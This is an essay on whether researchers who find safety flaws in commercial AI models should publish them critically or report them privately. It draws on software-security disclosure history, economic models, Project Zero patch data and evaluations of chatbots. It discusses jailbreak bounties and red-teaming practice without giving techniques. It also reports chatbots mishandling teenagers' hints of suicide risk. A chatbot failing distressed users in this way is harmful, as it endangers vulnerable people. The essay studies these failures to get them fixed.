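# Critical and constructive strategies for researchers who find safety problems in commercial AI models

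## Two ways to act on a safety problem in a company's AI model

Researchers outside AI companies regularly find safety problems in the companies' models. For instance, a chatbot may give dangerous advice to someone in distress or provide instructions that its safeguards should block. A researcher who finds such a problem can follow one of two broad strategies. The critical strategy is to publish the finding and name the company, either to pressure it or to warn users and regulators. The constructive strategy is to give the finding to the company, privately or in partnership, so that the company can fix the problem. People who work on software security have debated much the same choice for decades, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

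The broadest word for such a problem is "flaw", which *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A flaw can exist without an attacker and before anyone has been hurt. An event in which a flaw leads to real harm or loss is an "incident". Safety engineers call conditions that might lead to an incident a "hazard", while security specialists call them a "vulnerability".

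### One finding and five routes

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote the scenarios, one language model played the teenager, and another graded the chatbots against 22 safety criteria. When the teenager hinted at suicide, the chatbots failed to respond properly in 52% of cases. The team repeated the test with added instructions telling each chatbot that the user was a teenager and that safety came first, but the failure rate on these hints stayed at 52%. In one exchange, Grok 4.7 noted in its saved reasoning that the teenager was still thinking about self-harm, but its reply did not ask about it. A chatbot failed a scenario if it failed any version of it, which is a strict measure, and no real teenagers took part. Still, a researcher who saw this in a popular product would probably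 feel obliged to act.

One option is to take the finding to the press and publicly accuse the company of endangering children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, did this in August 2025. Its staff posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds and, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), classed more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 responses as dangerous. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) called the chatbot a "Fake Friend". The public hears the main result and a judgement of the company together. The company may learn of the problem no earlier than anyone else, and it decides on a fix while parents, reporters and legislators watch.

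Publication without notice can simply mean posting a paper that gives the failure rates and names the models, without contacting the company first. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, guidance from a long-standing clearing house for software vulnerabilities, reasons that customers can then protect themselves and demand action, and that other researchers can check the result. The company again decides whether to fix the flaw, but it learns the facts on the same day as everyone else.

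Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the company first and publishes after an agreed or announced period called the embargo. For the crisis-advice finding, the private report would contain the model version, the conversations and the failure rate. The company can choose to fix the problem during the embargo, but doing nothing will not prevent publication if the researcher keeps to the date.

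A bug bounty is a programme in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. The company sets the terms, which may include a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that bars the researcher from revealing findings without the company's consent. In July, OpenAI (2026) offered $50,000 for a way past its models' biological-weapons safeguards, and it requires everyone it accepts to sign an NDA. For an earlier round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) applied the NDA to all prompts, completions, findings and communications. Under such terms, only the company learns of the flaw, and it decides how to handle it and whether to tell the public.

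A bounty program may not accept the crisis-advice finding. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate, public bounty for safety problems. The company considers flaws outside the listed categories case by case, if they open a direct path to user harm and allow "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Bad advice to a suicidal teenager clearly meets the condition about harm. The condition about remediation is harder to meet, because the most obvious step, telling the chatbot that it was talking to a teenager, did not change the failure rate on indirect suicide risk.

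Finally, a researcher can work with the company in an ongoing partnership, with regular contact and sometimes access to models before release. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel call testing under contract "second-party" evaluation, which falls between a company's own tests and "third-party" tests by people who have no contract with it. The company learns about problems early and in detail, but the agreement determines how much the public learns. Even close partners do not control whether or how the company fixes a problem. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) draw on Gleave's experience as head of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. They write that the developers listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable and do not promise to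 act.

Whichever route a researcher takes, the company decides on the fix, because usually only the company can retrain or reconfigure its model. Models with downloadable weights are a partial exception, since anyone with the skill can alter a copy. But the researcher can choose who else will know enough to object if the company does nothing.

### What the two strategies disagree about

The terms "critical" and "constructive" combine three separate questions: whether the company hears about the problem first, whether the public ever hears about it, and whether the tone is condemning or helpful.

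| Route | Does the company hear first? | Does the public ever hear? | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public condemnation | Often not | Yes, at once | Condemning |
| Publication without notice | No | Yes, at once | Either, often neutral |
| Coordinated disclosure | Yes | Yes, after the embargo | Either |
| Bug bounty under an NDA | Yes | Only with the company's consent | Helpful |
| Standing partnership | Yes, sometimes before release | As far as the agreement allows | Helpful |

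An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others, so a researcher can combine the two approaches. One researcher may send a company a full report, wait out the embargo and then denounce the company by name for having done nothing. Another may publish without warning but include a remedy. The public paper by Mock and colleagues also combines the approaches. It ranks 18 chatbots by name, with overall failure rates from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and companies near the bottom will probably dislike the ranking. But the paper's tone is neutral, and it reports that added instructions for teenage users cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, a remedy that any developer can adapt. Organisations can combine the approaches too. Gleave's group tests models for the developers, and Gleave has publicly called the developers' reporting arrangements broken.

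If a researcher privately notifies a company of a problem and then publishes it, and the company later repairs the product, we cannot tell from the repair alone whether the private notice or the publication prompted it.

### How software security arrived at coordinated disclosure

Schneier (2001), who favours publishing security holes, gives a short history of the practice in the security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*. In the early years of computer networks, people who found a hole in a program usually told the vendor privately. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), founded in 1988, became the clearing house for these reports. Its staff verified them, alerted vendors and published the details once a fix was available. Because publication waited for a fix, vendors had little reason to hurry, and many holes stayed open for years. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to speak publicly.

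Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, immediately publishing everything they knew about a flaw on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. In *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman describe how hackers of the 1990s negotiated this practice and won acceptance as professional security experts partly through it. Vendors began to patch quickly, but attackers read the same lists. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called full disclosure "information anarchy" and pointed to Code Red, Nimda and other malicious programs whose makers had followed published demonstrations. Schneier replied that attackers often know of a flaw long before the vendor does, and that a return to secrecy would bring back denial and inaction.

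Schneier also illustrated the dispute with a graph of the danger from a vulnerability over time. The danger rises when someone discovers the vulnerability and again as word spreads. It jumps when someone writes a tool that lets unskilled people exploit it. After the patch it falls, but never to zero, because many users do not install patches. The area under the curve is the "window of exposure". Both sides wanted to reduce this area, but those who favoured secrecy hoped to keep the curve low by limiting knowledge of the vulnerability, while those who favoured publication hoped to bring the patch forward.

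Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between private reporting and immediate publication. In October 2000 CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish reported vulnerabilities 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch was available. The change addressed an old suspicion that Russ Cooper, who ran the NTBugtraq mailing list, described to Government Technology: people had always believed CERT "knew of things but never told anyone other than the vendor". Cooper saw the new rule as close to a middle road. The firm SecurityFocus, by contrast, often posted working attack code while attempts to reach the vendor were still going on. A year later, Schneier advised telling the vendor that publication would follow in a few weeks, and then publishing as promised.

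CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day period before publication. According to the policy, this is already a tough deadline for a large organisation, and a shorter one would not help much. Without the prospect of publication, though, people who find vulnerabilities often feel they must go public themselves to force the vendor to act. CERT/CC may publish earlier if attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, and later if the fix requires a change to an industry standard.

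As go-between, CERT/CC first checks the report and may decline the case. If it accepts, it contacts the vendor, sets a publication date and helps to develop and test a patch. It also warns "downstream" vendors, which build the faulty component into their own products. A week or two before publication, it shows a draft notice to the vendor and the reporter. If the vendor never answers, CERT/CC sends a reminder, then publishes anyway. It has the final say over its own notices, but the person who found the vulnerability can still publish at any time. An NDA removes that freedom. CERT/CC now also handles AI flaws. Its experts review reports submitted through FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, and arrange disclosure with the affected developers when a report warrants it, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*.

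### Why AI flaws fit the model badly

The procedure for software flaws is designed for cases where a programming mistake caused the flaw, the vendor can correct it, and a patch fully resolves it. AI flaws often don't meet one or more of these conditions.

Many safety problems have no simple fix. In the tests by Mock and colleagues, one set of added instructions cut failures over emotional dependence from 54% to 15% but did not reduce failures over indirect suicide risk. Many of the improved replies moved only from failing to partly adequate. The team also examined the reasoning text that nine chatbots saved before answering, and found no single missing step that a developer could put back. When that text did not mention the risk, 66% of replies failed. When it mentioned the risk but did not include a plan for every necessary action, 58% failed, and even with a complete plan, 14% did. Developers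 and researchers disagree about how hard repairs are. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks, inputs that make a model give answers its safeguards should block, takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

Longpre and Appel call some flaws "transferable" because a weakness in one system is often present in similar ones. An early case in CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) concerned classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Every classifier trained with gradient descent, the standard method, could be fooled by inputs designed for that purpose. CERT/CC did not know whom to contact, because the inventors of the method had deployed nothing and nobody had a list of the products that used it. Companies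 that make chatbots are easy to find, but Longpre and colleagues point out that those who receive reports do not share them by default, so the researcher has to notify each company separately. If the researcher agrees to an embargo with only one developer, the other companies' users remain exposed, and publishing once that developer has fixed the flaw reveals it in the other companies' products.

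A commercial model can also change while researchers are studying it. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026, and six of the models were released during the study. The team's simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused each suggestion of outside help. In all five product lines where the team could compare two versions, the newer version stopped suggesting outside help sooner, and in the two OpenAI lines persistence fell by about half. The researchers could not tell why, and a company might well not have noticed the change. Newer versions can also be better, and the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports marked improvement over earlier versions in responses to young users who state suicidal thoughts outright. A finding can therefore be out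 of date by the end of an embargo, or a company can appear to have acted on a report when it has only replaced the model.

People can also dispute whether an answer is harmful at all. A program that lets a stranger read someone's files is clearly faulty, but Nepal and colleagues say it is an open question how often a chatbot should repeat a crisis line's number to a person who has refused it. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through nearly all ten refusals, but after the user changed the subject, it asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The Claude models rarely repeated the recommendation and asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user kept refusing. Clinicians could reasonably disagree about which is worse. A company can contest a report of either behaviour in good faith, or it can use the uncertainty as an excuse.

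### Flaws that attackers can use

Much of the case for an embargo is that attackers could use what researchers publish. Anyone who reads a working jailbreak for dangerous biological or chemical information can use it until the company blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want far more openness than current bounties allow, agree that a powerful jailbreak is not safe to post on social media.

Poor crisis advice and bias, where a system works worse for one group than for another, endanger ordinary users whether or not anyone publishes the problem. Learning that chatbots miss half of the indirect signs of suicide risk doesn't help anyone cause harm. An embargo may still be useful, because the company can correct errors in the report and may fix the product sooner if its engineers are not busy with a scandal. But in the meantime parents and schools will go on recommending or permitting the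 product without knowing what the researcher knows, and the benefits of an embargo have to outweigh that.

Researchers can publish part of a study and withhold the rest. Mock and colleagues published their failure rates, criteria and prompts but withheld the full scenarios and transcripts, because some contain requests for suicide methods or accounts of abuse. CERT/CC calls this kind of choice limited disclosure, which gives the public enough information to protect itself but keeps private the details that would help someone do harm. A researcher with a jailbreak can likewise announce that it exists and how severe it is without showing how it works. But withholding details makes a report less credible. Schneier complained that vendors dismissed vague reports as unreal and reports without example code as theoretical.

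### The claims to test

People who study AI flaw reporting tend to think poorly of both strategies. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), the researcher Shayne Longpre describes people either emailing a flaw discreetly to the developer and never hearing about it again, or publicizing it on social media to shame the developer. Longpre thinks neither approach ensures that the flaw gets fixed.

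- The claim for the critical strategy: does public exposure make companies fix problems that they would otherwise leave alone?
- The charge against it: does exposure arm attackers or embarrass the company without getting the problem fixed?
- The claim for the constructive strategy: does a company that hears privately, and in detail, repair the flaw sooner and with less harm to users?
- The charge against it: does private reporting let a company bury the finding while people go on using the product?

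No one has randomly assigned researchers to the two strategies and compared the results, so the available evidence is less direct. Economists have modelled how vendors respond to the threat of publication, and software patch records allow some check on the models. For AI products, researchers have repeated external audits (tests by people who do not work for the maker) after naming the companies. The best known is Gender Shades, a 2018 test of commercial face-analysis systems. Scorecards, which are published ratings of several named companies on the same criteria, also allow comparison over time. The outcomes of private reports are harder to trace, because both successes and failures may stay secret, and the channels open to researchers still vary greatly between AI companies.

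Case histories of advocacy groups and academic centres cover what measurements miss, including a possible radical flank effect, in which the harsher members of a movement change how others receive its moderate members. Records of funding, access and legal conflict show what researchers lose through their choice of strategy, and how much those losses depend on a safe harbor, a promise by a company or in law not to punish research done in good faith.

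## What theory and software patch records say about publication

A software vendor decides when to repair a vulnerability, but its users suffer most of the damage from a delay. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) builds an economic model of this mismatch. The model shows when a threat to publish should help, and anyone can check its assumptions against patch records.

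### Why a vendor patches too late

Two parties make decisions in the model. A body such as CERT/CC, acting in the public interest, learns of a vulnerability and sets a protected period, after which it will publish the vulnerability. The vendor knows the date and decides when to release a patch. A quick patch costs more than a slow one because the vendor has to take engineers off other work. Until the patch is released, attackers may find the vulnerability on their own, and the chance of this grows with time. Publication reveals the vulnerability to all attackers at once. Once released, the patch protects the users who install it.

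The vendor picks the patch date that minimizes the sum of the patch's cost and its own share of users' losses. Since it ignores the rest of the losses, it usually patches later than would be best for everyone. A shorter protected period can correct this, because attacks increase after publication and the vendor bears part of the extra losses, which gives it a reason to finish earlier. Sometimes it releases the patch on the day of publication.

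In this model, the best policy is usually to protect the details for a limited period and then publish them. Immediate publication gives attackers the details before any vendor could have written a patch, and permanent secrecy lets the vendor patch when it prefers while attackers keep searching. The best length for the protected period depends on how fast attackers would find the flaw anyway and how strongly the vendor reacts.

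In Arora and colleagues' model, a longer protected period does not always produce a better patch, although vendors often say they need time to do the job properly. Arora and colleagues also consider that some users can protect themselves after publication, for example by switching off a feature. This tends to favour a shorter period, but users who cannot protect themselves may end up worse off.

### A worked example

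This example uses invented numbers and simplifies the model. Suppose fixing a flaw by day t costs the vendor 90,000/t, so a fix by day 10 costs 9,000 and a fix by day 90 costs 1,000. Users lose 100 a day until the fix. The total cost to society is 90,000/t + 100t. It is lowest, at 6,000, on day 30, when one more day of waiting would save the vendor as much as it would cost users (90,000/t² = 100).

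A vendor that bears one ninth of the harm loses about 11.1 for each day of delay instead of 100, so the same calculation gives day 90. The fix then costs 1,000 and users lose 9,000, for a total of 10,000.

Now a researcher announces plans to publish on day 45. The vendor loses an additional amount r in reputation for each later day without a fix. On day 45, the vendor would still save 44.4 by waiting another day but would bear 11.1 of harm, so r must be at least 33.3 to make waiting unprofitable. If r is only 10, the vendor accepts the bad press and fixes the flaw on about day 65.

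| When the researcher publishes | Reputational cost per late day | Day of the fix | Total cost if publication adds no misuse | Total cost if publication raises harm to 500 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 90 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Day 45 | 33.3 or more | 45 | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| Day 45 | 10 | About 65 | About 7,900 | About 16,000 |
| Day 65 | 10 | About 65 | About 7,900 | About 7,900 |
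| At once | 33.3 | 45 | 6,500 | 24,500 |

The totals leave out the reputational cost itself, on the assumption that rivals gain what the vendor loses.

Publishing on a deadline that the vendor will miss can be worse than not publishing. With r at 10 and publication on day 45, attackers have the details for 20 days while users have no fix, and the total rises to about 16,000, compared with 10,000 if nobody had published. Moving publication to day 65 avoids this without delaying the fix. Similarly, when r is 33.3, publishing at once gives attackers the details early without speeding up the fix, since the vendor still takes until day 45.

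The last column also assumes that the vendor bears none of the *extra* harm from misuse. If it bore a ninth of that harm too, it would lose about 66 for each day after publication, even with r at 10, and would finish by day 45. In the 2008 model the vendor bears such a share, which is why publication makes it hurry. The dangerous case is therefore a flaw that harms people who have no dealings with the company. A jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon comes close, because most of the people at risk are not the developer's customers.

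The calculation looks quite different for flaws that attackers can't use. Even weak pressure leads to less total harm than silence (7,900 against 10,000), and publication may also reduce the harm directly. Suppose the researcher publishes at once, r is 10, and users who have read the warning avoid half of the harm. The vendor now fixes the flaw later, on about day 76, because its own share of the harm has also shrunk. But the total harm falls to about 5,000, lower than any total in the table, which the repair date alone would not show.

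The best approach depends on the company as well as the flaw. A company that already bears most of the harm, for example because business customers can sue it or leave, needs little more than a clear private report. A publication deadline works best on a consumer brand that bears little of the harm but fears bad press. It will have little effect on a developer that neither bears the harm nor minds the publicity. If that developer's flaw is exploitable, publishing the details mainly hurts users, and the researcher would do better to find someone who can penalize delay, such as a regulator or a large customer.

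### Whether publication speeds up patches

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested the prediction on real patch dates. They combined records from CERT/CC, which had a 45-day embargo, and SecurityFocus, which often published without waiting. They estimated that, at any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so after disclosure as before it.

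*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), the team's conference version, put the increase at a similar 137%. It also estimated that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe vulnerabilities sooner than mild ones, and open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones.

The same records provide some support for the constructive strategy. Vendors responded more slowly to vulnerabilities that CERT/CC had not handled. The team suggests this was because CERT/CC had better communication with vendors and gave them useful analysis. So a public deadline and a competent private report seem to help independently, and a researcher can offer both.

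These estimates deserve some caution because vulnerabilities were not randomly assigned to publication or secrecy. The people who posted details on a mailing list may have chosen different flaws, or different vendors, from the people who went to CERT/CC. Shape of Code (2016), a software engineering blog, plotted how long vulnerabilities in the team's 2001 to 2003 data survived without a patch, and presented the curves as evidence against the popular belief that publicity hurries vendors. The plot doesn't adjust for severity, type of vendor or CERT/CC's involvement, so it does not refute the team's estimate. But it does mean that the effect appears only after statistical adjustment, so readers have to trust that the adjustment captured the important differences.

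### Whether publication brings attacks

Critics of publication object that it helps attackers. In *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) set out to measure attackers' and vendors' reactions together. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied attackers using data from honeypots, decoy computers that record attempted break-ins. On average, vulnerabilities with a patch attracted more attacks than either secret vulnerabilities or public ones without a patch.

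When a vendor patched a vulnerability that the public did not yet know about, attacks spiked and then declined, presumably because attackers could work out the flaw from the patch. When the vulnerability was already public, the patch reduced attacks at first. A company that silently patches a flaw therefore still discloses it to anyone willing to examine the update, while ordinary users may not realise they need to install it.

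Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records from 11 million computers for attacks that began before the vulnerability was public. They found 18 such vulnerabilities, which attackers had used for 312 days on average before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. The study supports arguments both for and against publication, since secrecy had given users a false sense of safety but disclosure was followed by far more attacks. The earlier attacks were few and probably aimed at selected victims, whereas disclosure made the same methods available to everyone else. The sample is small and contains only vulnerabilities that attackers had already found valuable.

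*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares vulnerabilities that became known through full disclosure with those that went through limited disclosure. With full disclosure, the first attack came sooner and attacks reached more targets, but the total volume of attacks did not change. Attacks came earlier in the vulnerability's life, when fewer users had protection. This supports an embargo for exploitable flaws, but it is weaker evidence for permanent secrecy, because attacks eventually came under limited disclosure too.

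### What Project Zero's deadlines achieved

The longest modern record of a publication deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that has looked for vulnerabilities in widely used software since 2014. Its researchers had previously let vendors decide when to publish for over a decade. Project Zero (2019) recalls that many fixes took more than six months and some never arrived. The team switched to a fixed 90-day limit, after which it published with or without a patch. In February 2015 it added a 14-day grace period for vendors that promised a fix within that time.

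From then until July 2025, Project Zero counted 1,927 vulnerabilities. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period, so the team published only 60 without a patch. Over seven years, one vendor became 40% faster at responding to bugs in the same product, and another began releasing security updates twice as often. This is a large improvement if the team remembers the earlier period accurately. However, that period has no published figures, and vendors also had other reasons to modernise their update systems in the years that followed.

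Some of the numbers make the policy look more effective than it was. Google (2015) announced that, within 90 days, vendors had fixed 85% of the first 154 repaired bugs and 95% of the 73 bugs both reported and fixed after 1 October 2014. But the announcement came only about four and a half months after that date. The 95% figure therefore included bugs reported in December only if vendors had fixed them quickly, and it left out those still unrepaired.

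Schoen (2022), a member of the team, published a more careful breakdown of 376 reports from 2019 to 2021. Vendors had fixed 351 and declined to fix 14. The average time to a fix fell from 67 days for bugs reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021. Most of the large vendors improved only a little. Apple's average fell from 71 days to 64 and Microsoft's from 85 to 76, while Google's own rose from 49 to 53. The average for a long list of smaller vendors fell from 63 days to 29, but Schoen warns that the team may just have picked different targets.

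The latest records show no steady progress. Project Zero now lists its reports in two public tables, *reporting transparency 2025* and *reporting transparency*, the second of which runs to 3 November 2026. The figures below leave out one duplicate entry, one report that the vendor closed without a fix, and reports from 2026 that had not yet reached their deadline.

| Reports | Number | Fixed within 90 days | Source |
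|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,927 | 1,629 (85%) | Project Zero |
| 2019 to 2021, fixed bugs only | 346 | 294 (85%) | Schoen |
| June to December 2025 | 38 | 24 (63%) | Project Zero |
| January to early August 2026 | 46 | 37 (80%) | Project Zero |

There are so few recent reports that a handful of slow products can change the percentage a lot. Five of the six reports from 2026 that were overdue and unfixed in November concerned Google's own Android and Pixel. Three of the slowest repairs from 2025, at about 200 days each, were in BigWave, another Google component. A deadline from inside the same company, with publication to follow, was evidently not enough to get these flaws fixed in time.

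Other vendors do seem to work towards the date. Microsoft's 12 Windows repairs in the 2025 table each took 75 to 103 days. The model predicts this kind of clustering, although Microsoft's monthly update schedule may contribute to it. The maintainers of FreeType, a small open-source project that draws fonts, fixed each of their four bugs in 2026 in zero to four days, so they were very unlikely to be working towards day 90.

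Much of the delay comes after the repair is written. For the 75 open-source browser bugs that Schoen could trace step by step, a public patch appeared after 8.8 days on average, and the vendor took another 37.3 days to ship it to users. For WebKit, the engine of Apple's browser, the second step took 61 days, during which anyone watching the public code could study the flaw. Pressure to release sooner is useful here because the hard part of the engineering is already done.

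We can't tell from this record what the same vendors would have done without a deadline, since every report in it carried one. Project Zero is also an unusual reporter. Schoen points out that vendors may act faster for it because it does publish and because they trust its reports. An unknown researcher who sets the same 90-day deadline does not have that reputation. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its bugs over those reported by others. In those cases, a deadline speeds up one repair by delaying another, possibly of a worse flaw.

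Project Zero also disputes that publishing a flaw after a vendor misses the deadline endangers users. It usually publishes only one of several flaws that an attacker would need to combine, and it argues that anyone able to combine them could have found a substitute for the published one. This argument is plausible for the specialised bugs the team works on, but it would not hold for a jailbreak that consists of a paragraph of text, because a reader can use it as it stands.

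### Why deadlines are getting shorter

In July 2025 the team announced a trial of a step between silence and publication (Willis, 2025). It would name the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report, but give no technical details. The main purpose was to alert companies that build the faulty component into their own products. A similar dated notice about a dangerous jailbreak would let customers check later whether the company had dealt with it.

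By November 2026, language models had changed the tradeoffs for everyone who reports software flaws. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) explains that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and that attackers have the same tools. Attackers can also derive an attack from a patch almost at once, so withholding details after the patch protects hardly anyone. The team has therefore dropped the grace period and the 30-day delay after a fix. It will publish 90 days after the report, whether or not the flaw has been fixed. The limit will drop to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028.

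If attackers find flaws more easily, users lose more during the embargo. In the worked example, raising the daily loss from 100 to 400 moves the best day for a fix from day 30 to day 15. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a related result with a model in which a vendor's update reveals a flaw to a hacker who reads it. In that model, disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker could search for unknown flaws with little effort, because secrecy then hides very little.

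Silvanovich reports three objections that vendors raised to the new limits. An abrupt change would expose users while vendors were still rebuilding their processes. Engineers might repair a minor bug that has a deadline before a serious one that doesn't. A vendor that sees no chance of meeting the date may stop trying, which is another form of the r = 10 problem. The gradual schedule is meant to address these objections.

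Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) made a similar change for flaws that the company reports in other people's software. From January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious vulnerabilities and 45 for the rest, instead of 90. It says that independent rediscovery of bugs is becoming more common. It admits that some of its reports on serious vulnerabilities went unpublished past the old 90-day limit, and it gave those maintainers 30 more days. The extra time may have been kind to overworked volunteers, but a deadline only puts pressure on maintainers who expect the reporter to keep it.

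### Why a company may prefer a moderate partner

The disclosure model takes the reputational cost r as given. Research on activists and firms covers where this cost comes from and what companies do to avoid it. Baron (2001), in *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy*, uses the term "private politics" for attempts to change a company's conduct without going through government, such as by threatening a boycott.

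Baron and Diermeier's *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (2007) describes a campaign as a demand, a promised reward if the company agrees, and a threatened harm if it refuses. In the simplest version, the company agrees when the demand costs it less than the reward and the avoided harm are worth together. An activist can therefore ask for more by threatening more harm or by offering a reward, such as an endorsement. Because the activist also chooses its target, companies have a reason to improve before anyone attacks them and to build a reputation for fighting back.

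A critic who condemns a product whatever its maker does offers the company no reward for repairing it, so the company can reduce the harm to itself only by waiting for attention to move elsewhere. In this model, groups that never publicly praise a company for repairing its product make their next threat less effective.

In Baron's *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (2012), confrontational and cooperative organisations coexist, and a company may work with a cooperative one to lower the risk of a confrontation. In an invented example, a partner asks for safety changes that would cost the company 40. The changes would cut the chance of a hostile campaign, which would cost the company 200, from 50% to 20%. That saves an expected 60, so the partnership is worth having. If no hostile group existed, the company would save nothing and would have no selfish reason to spend the 40, so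 the moderate partner's influence depends on the hostile group, even if the two have no contact.

The environmental movement provides the standard cases, many of which Lyon collected in *Good Cop/Bad Cop* (2010), a volume on how environmental groups deal with business. In a well-known example, McDonald's agreed in 1990 to give up its polystyrene foam packaging while it was working on waste with the Environmental Defense Fund, a moderate group, and grassroots campaigners were attacking it over the foam. Both the Fund and the campaigners could claim the victory, and each probably needed the other. A single organisation can also try to both cooperate with companies and campaign against them, as the children's media group Common Sense Media has done with AI companies.

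The arrangement works only if the partnership makes an attack less likely. A critic who regards every partner as a sell-out will attack regardless, and then the company has nothing to gain from the moderate group. A partner can also ask for too little. If changes costing 5 were enough to lower the chance of a campaign from 50% to 20%, the company would gladly pay for them, and the critic would lose much of its leverage in exchange for a trivial repair.

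Harsh scrutiny can also make companies secretive. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) models a company that chooses what to reveal about its environmental record, knowing that an activist may check and punish it for presenting only the good parts. Under some conditions, the company reveals less as a result. AI developers face a comparable choice about publishing their own safety tests. If critics use the published failures against a company and ignore competitors that publish nothing, every developer has an incentive not to publish.

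### Evidence on the radical flank effect

The idea that a harsh group changes how people receive a moderate one has a longer history in sociology. Haines (1984), in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights*, found that outside donations to moderate American civil rights organisations rose during the 1960s as radical groups became more active. Donors seem to have wanted an alternative to the radicals. But much else changed in American politics that decade, and the funding records alone aren't enough to separate the causes.

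Experiments can show how a radical group affects public opinion of a moderate group in the same movement. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read the same description of a moderate group, but the researchers varied the tactics and aims of a second group in the movement. When the second group used radical tactics such as property destruction, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. Radical aims without radical tactics did not produce the effect.

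A field study is consistent with this. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, surveyed people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a major motorway around London in November 2022. Those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The researchers did not control who noticed the protest, so this is a correlation, not an experimental result.

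Other results are less encouraging for radicals. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which extreme protest, such as blocking highways or vandalism, lowered support for the movement that used it. In five of the six, it also lowered support for the cause. Moderates could still benefit, because the public can like a moderate group better by comparison while caring less about the issue. For someone who wants safer products, the loss of public concern could easily outweigh the moderates' gain.

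The benefit is harder to find in studies of political outcomes than in studies of opinions. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. A simultaneous armed struggle did not improve a campaign's chances of success, and it was associated with lower popular participation, which reduced those chances.

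The theory of the moderate partner is plausible for AI companies, but the experiments support it only indirectly. The tactics they studied ranged from armed struggle to milder ones that most people still disapprove of, whereas publishing accurate test results that name a company is lawful and fairly ordinary. If radical tactics drive the effect, a critical report may be too mild to make anyone else look moderate. The participants were also members of the public, not managers deciding whether to admit outside researchers. Such a manager considers the company's costs, and Baron's model addresses that decision more directly than any of these opinion studies.

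### Which assumptions fail for AI models

The disclosure model assumes that a fix happens on a specific date. For many AI flaws, the company can only lower a failure rate, and the researcher and company may disagree about how low the rate must be. Even in ordinary software, Silvanovich describes repeated exchanges with vendors about whether a bug counts as fixed, and Project Zero no longer makes its deadlines depend on whether a bug is considered fixed. A deadline for an AI flaw would need a stated test and threshold, or it would have to expire whether or not the flaw was fixed, as Project Zero's deadlines do.

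A software patch is also mostly a one-time expense, and waiting makes it cheaper. A safeguard in a chatbot can have a continuing cost, for example if the chatbot refuses more legitimate requests or people spend less time with it. If the safeguard in the worked example costs the vendor 30 a day in lost business for as long as it is in place, the vendor is better off never fixing the flaw. Leaving it unfixed costs the vendor only 21.1 a day (11.1 in harm and 10 in reputation), even though users lose 100 a day. No publication date changes this. Criticism that continued for as long as the problem did would change it, but a single disclosure rarely leads to such sustained criticism.

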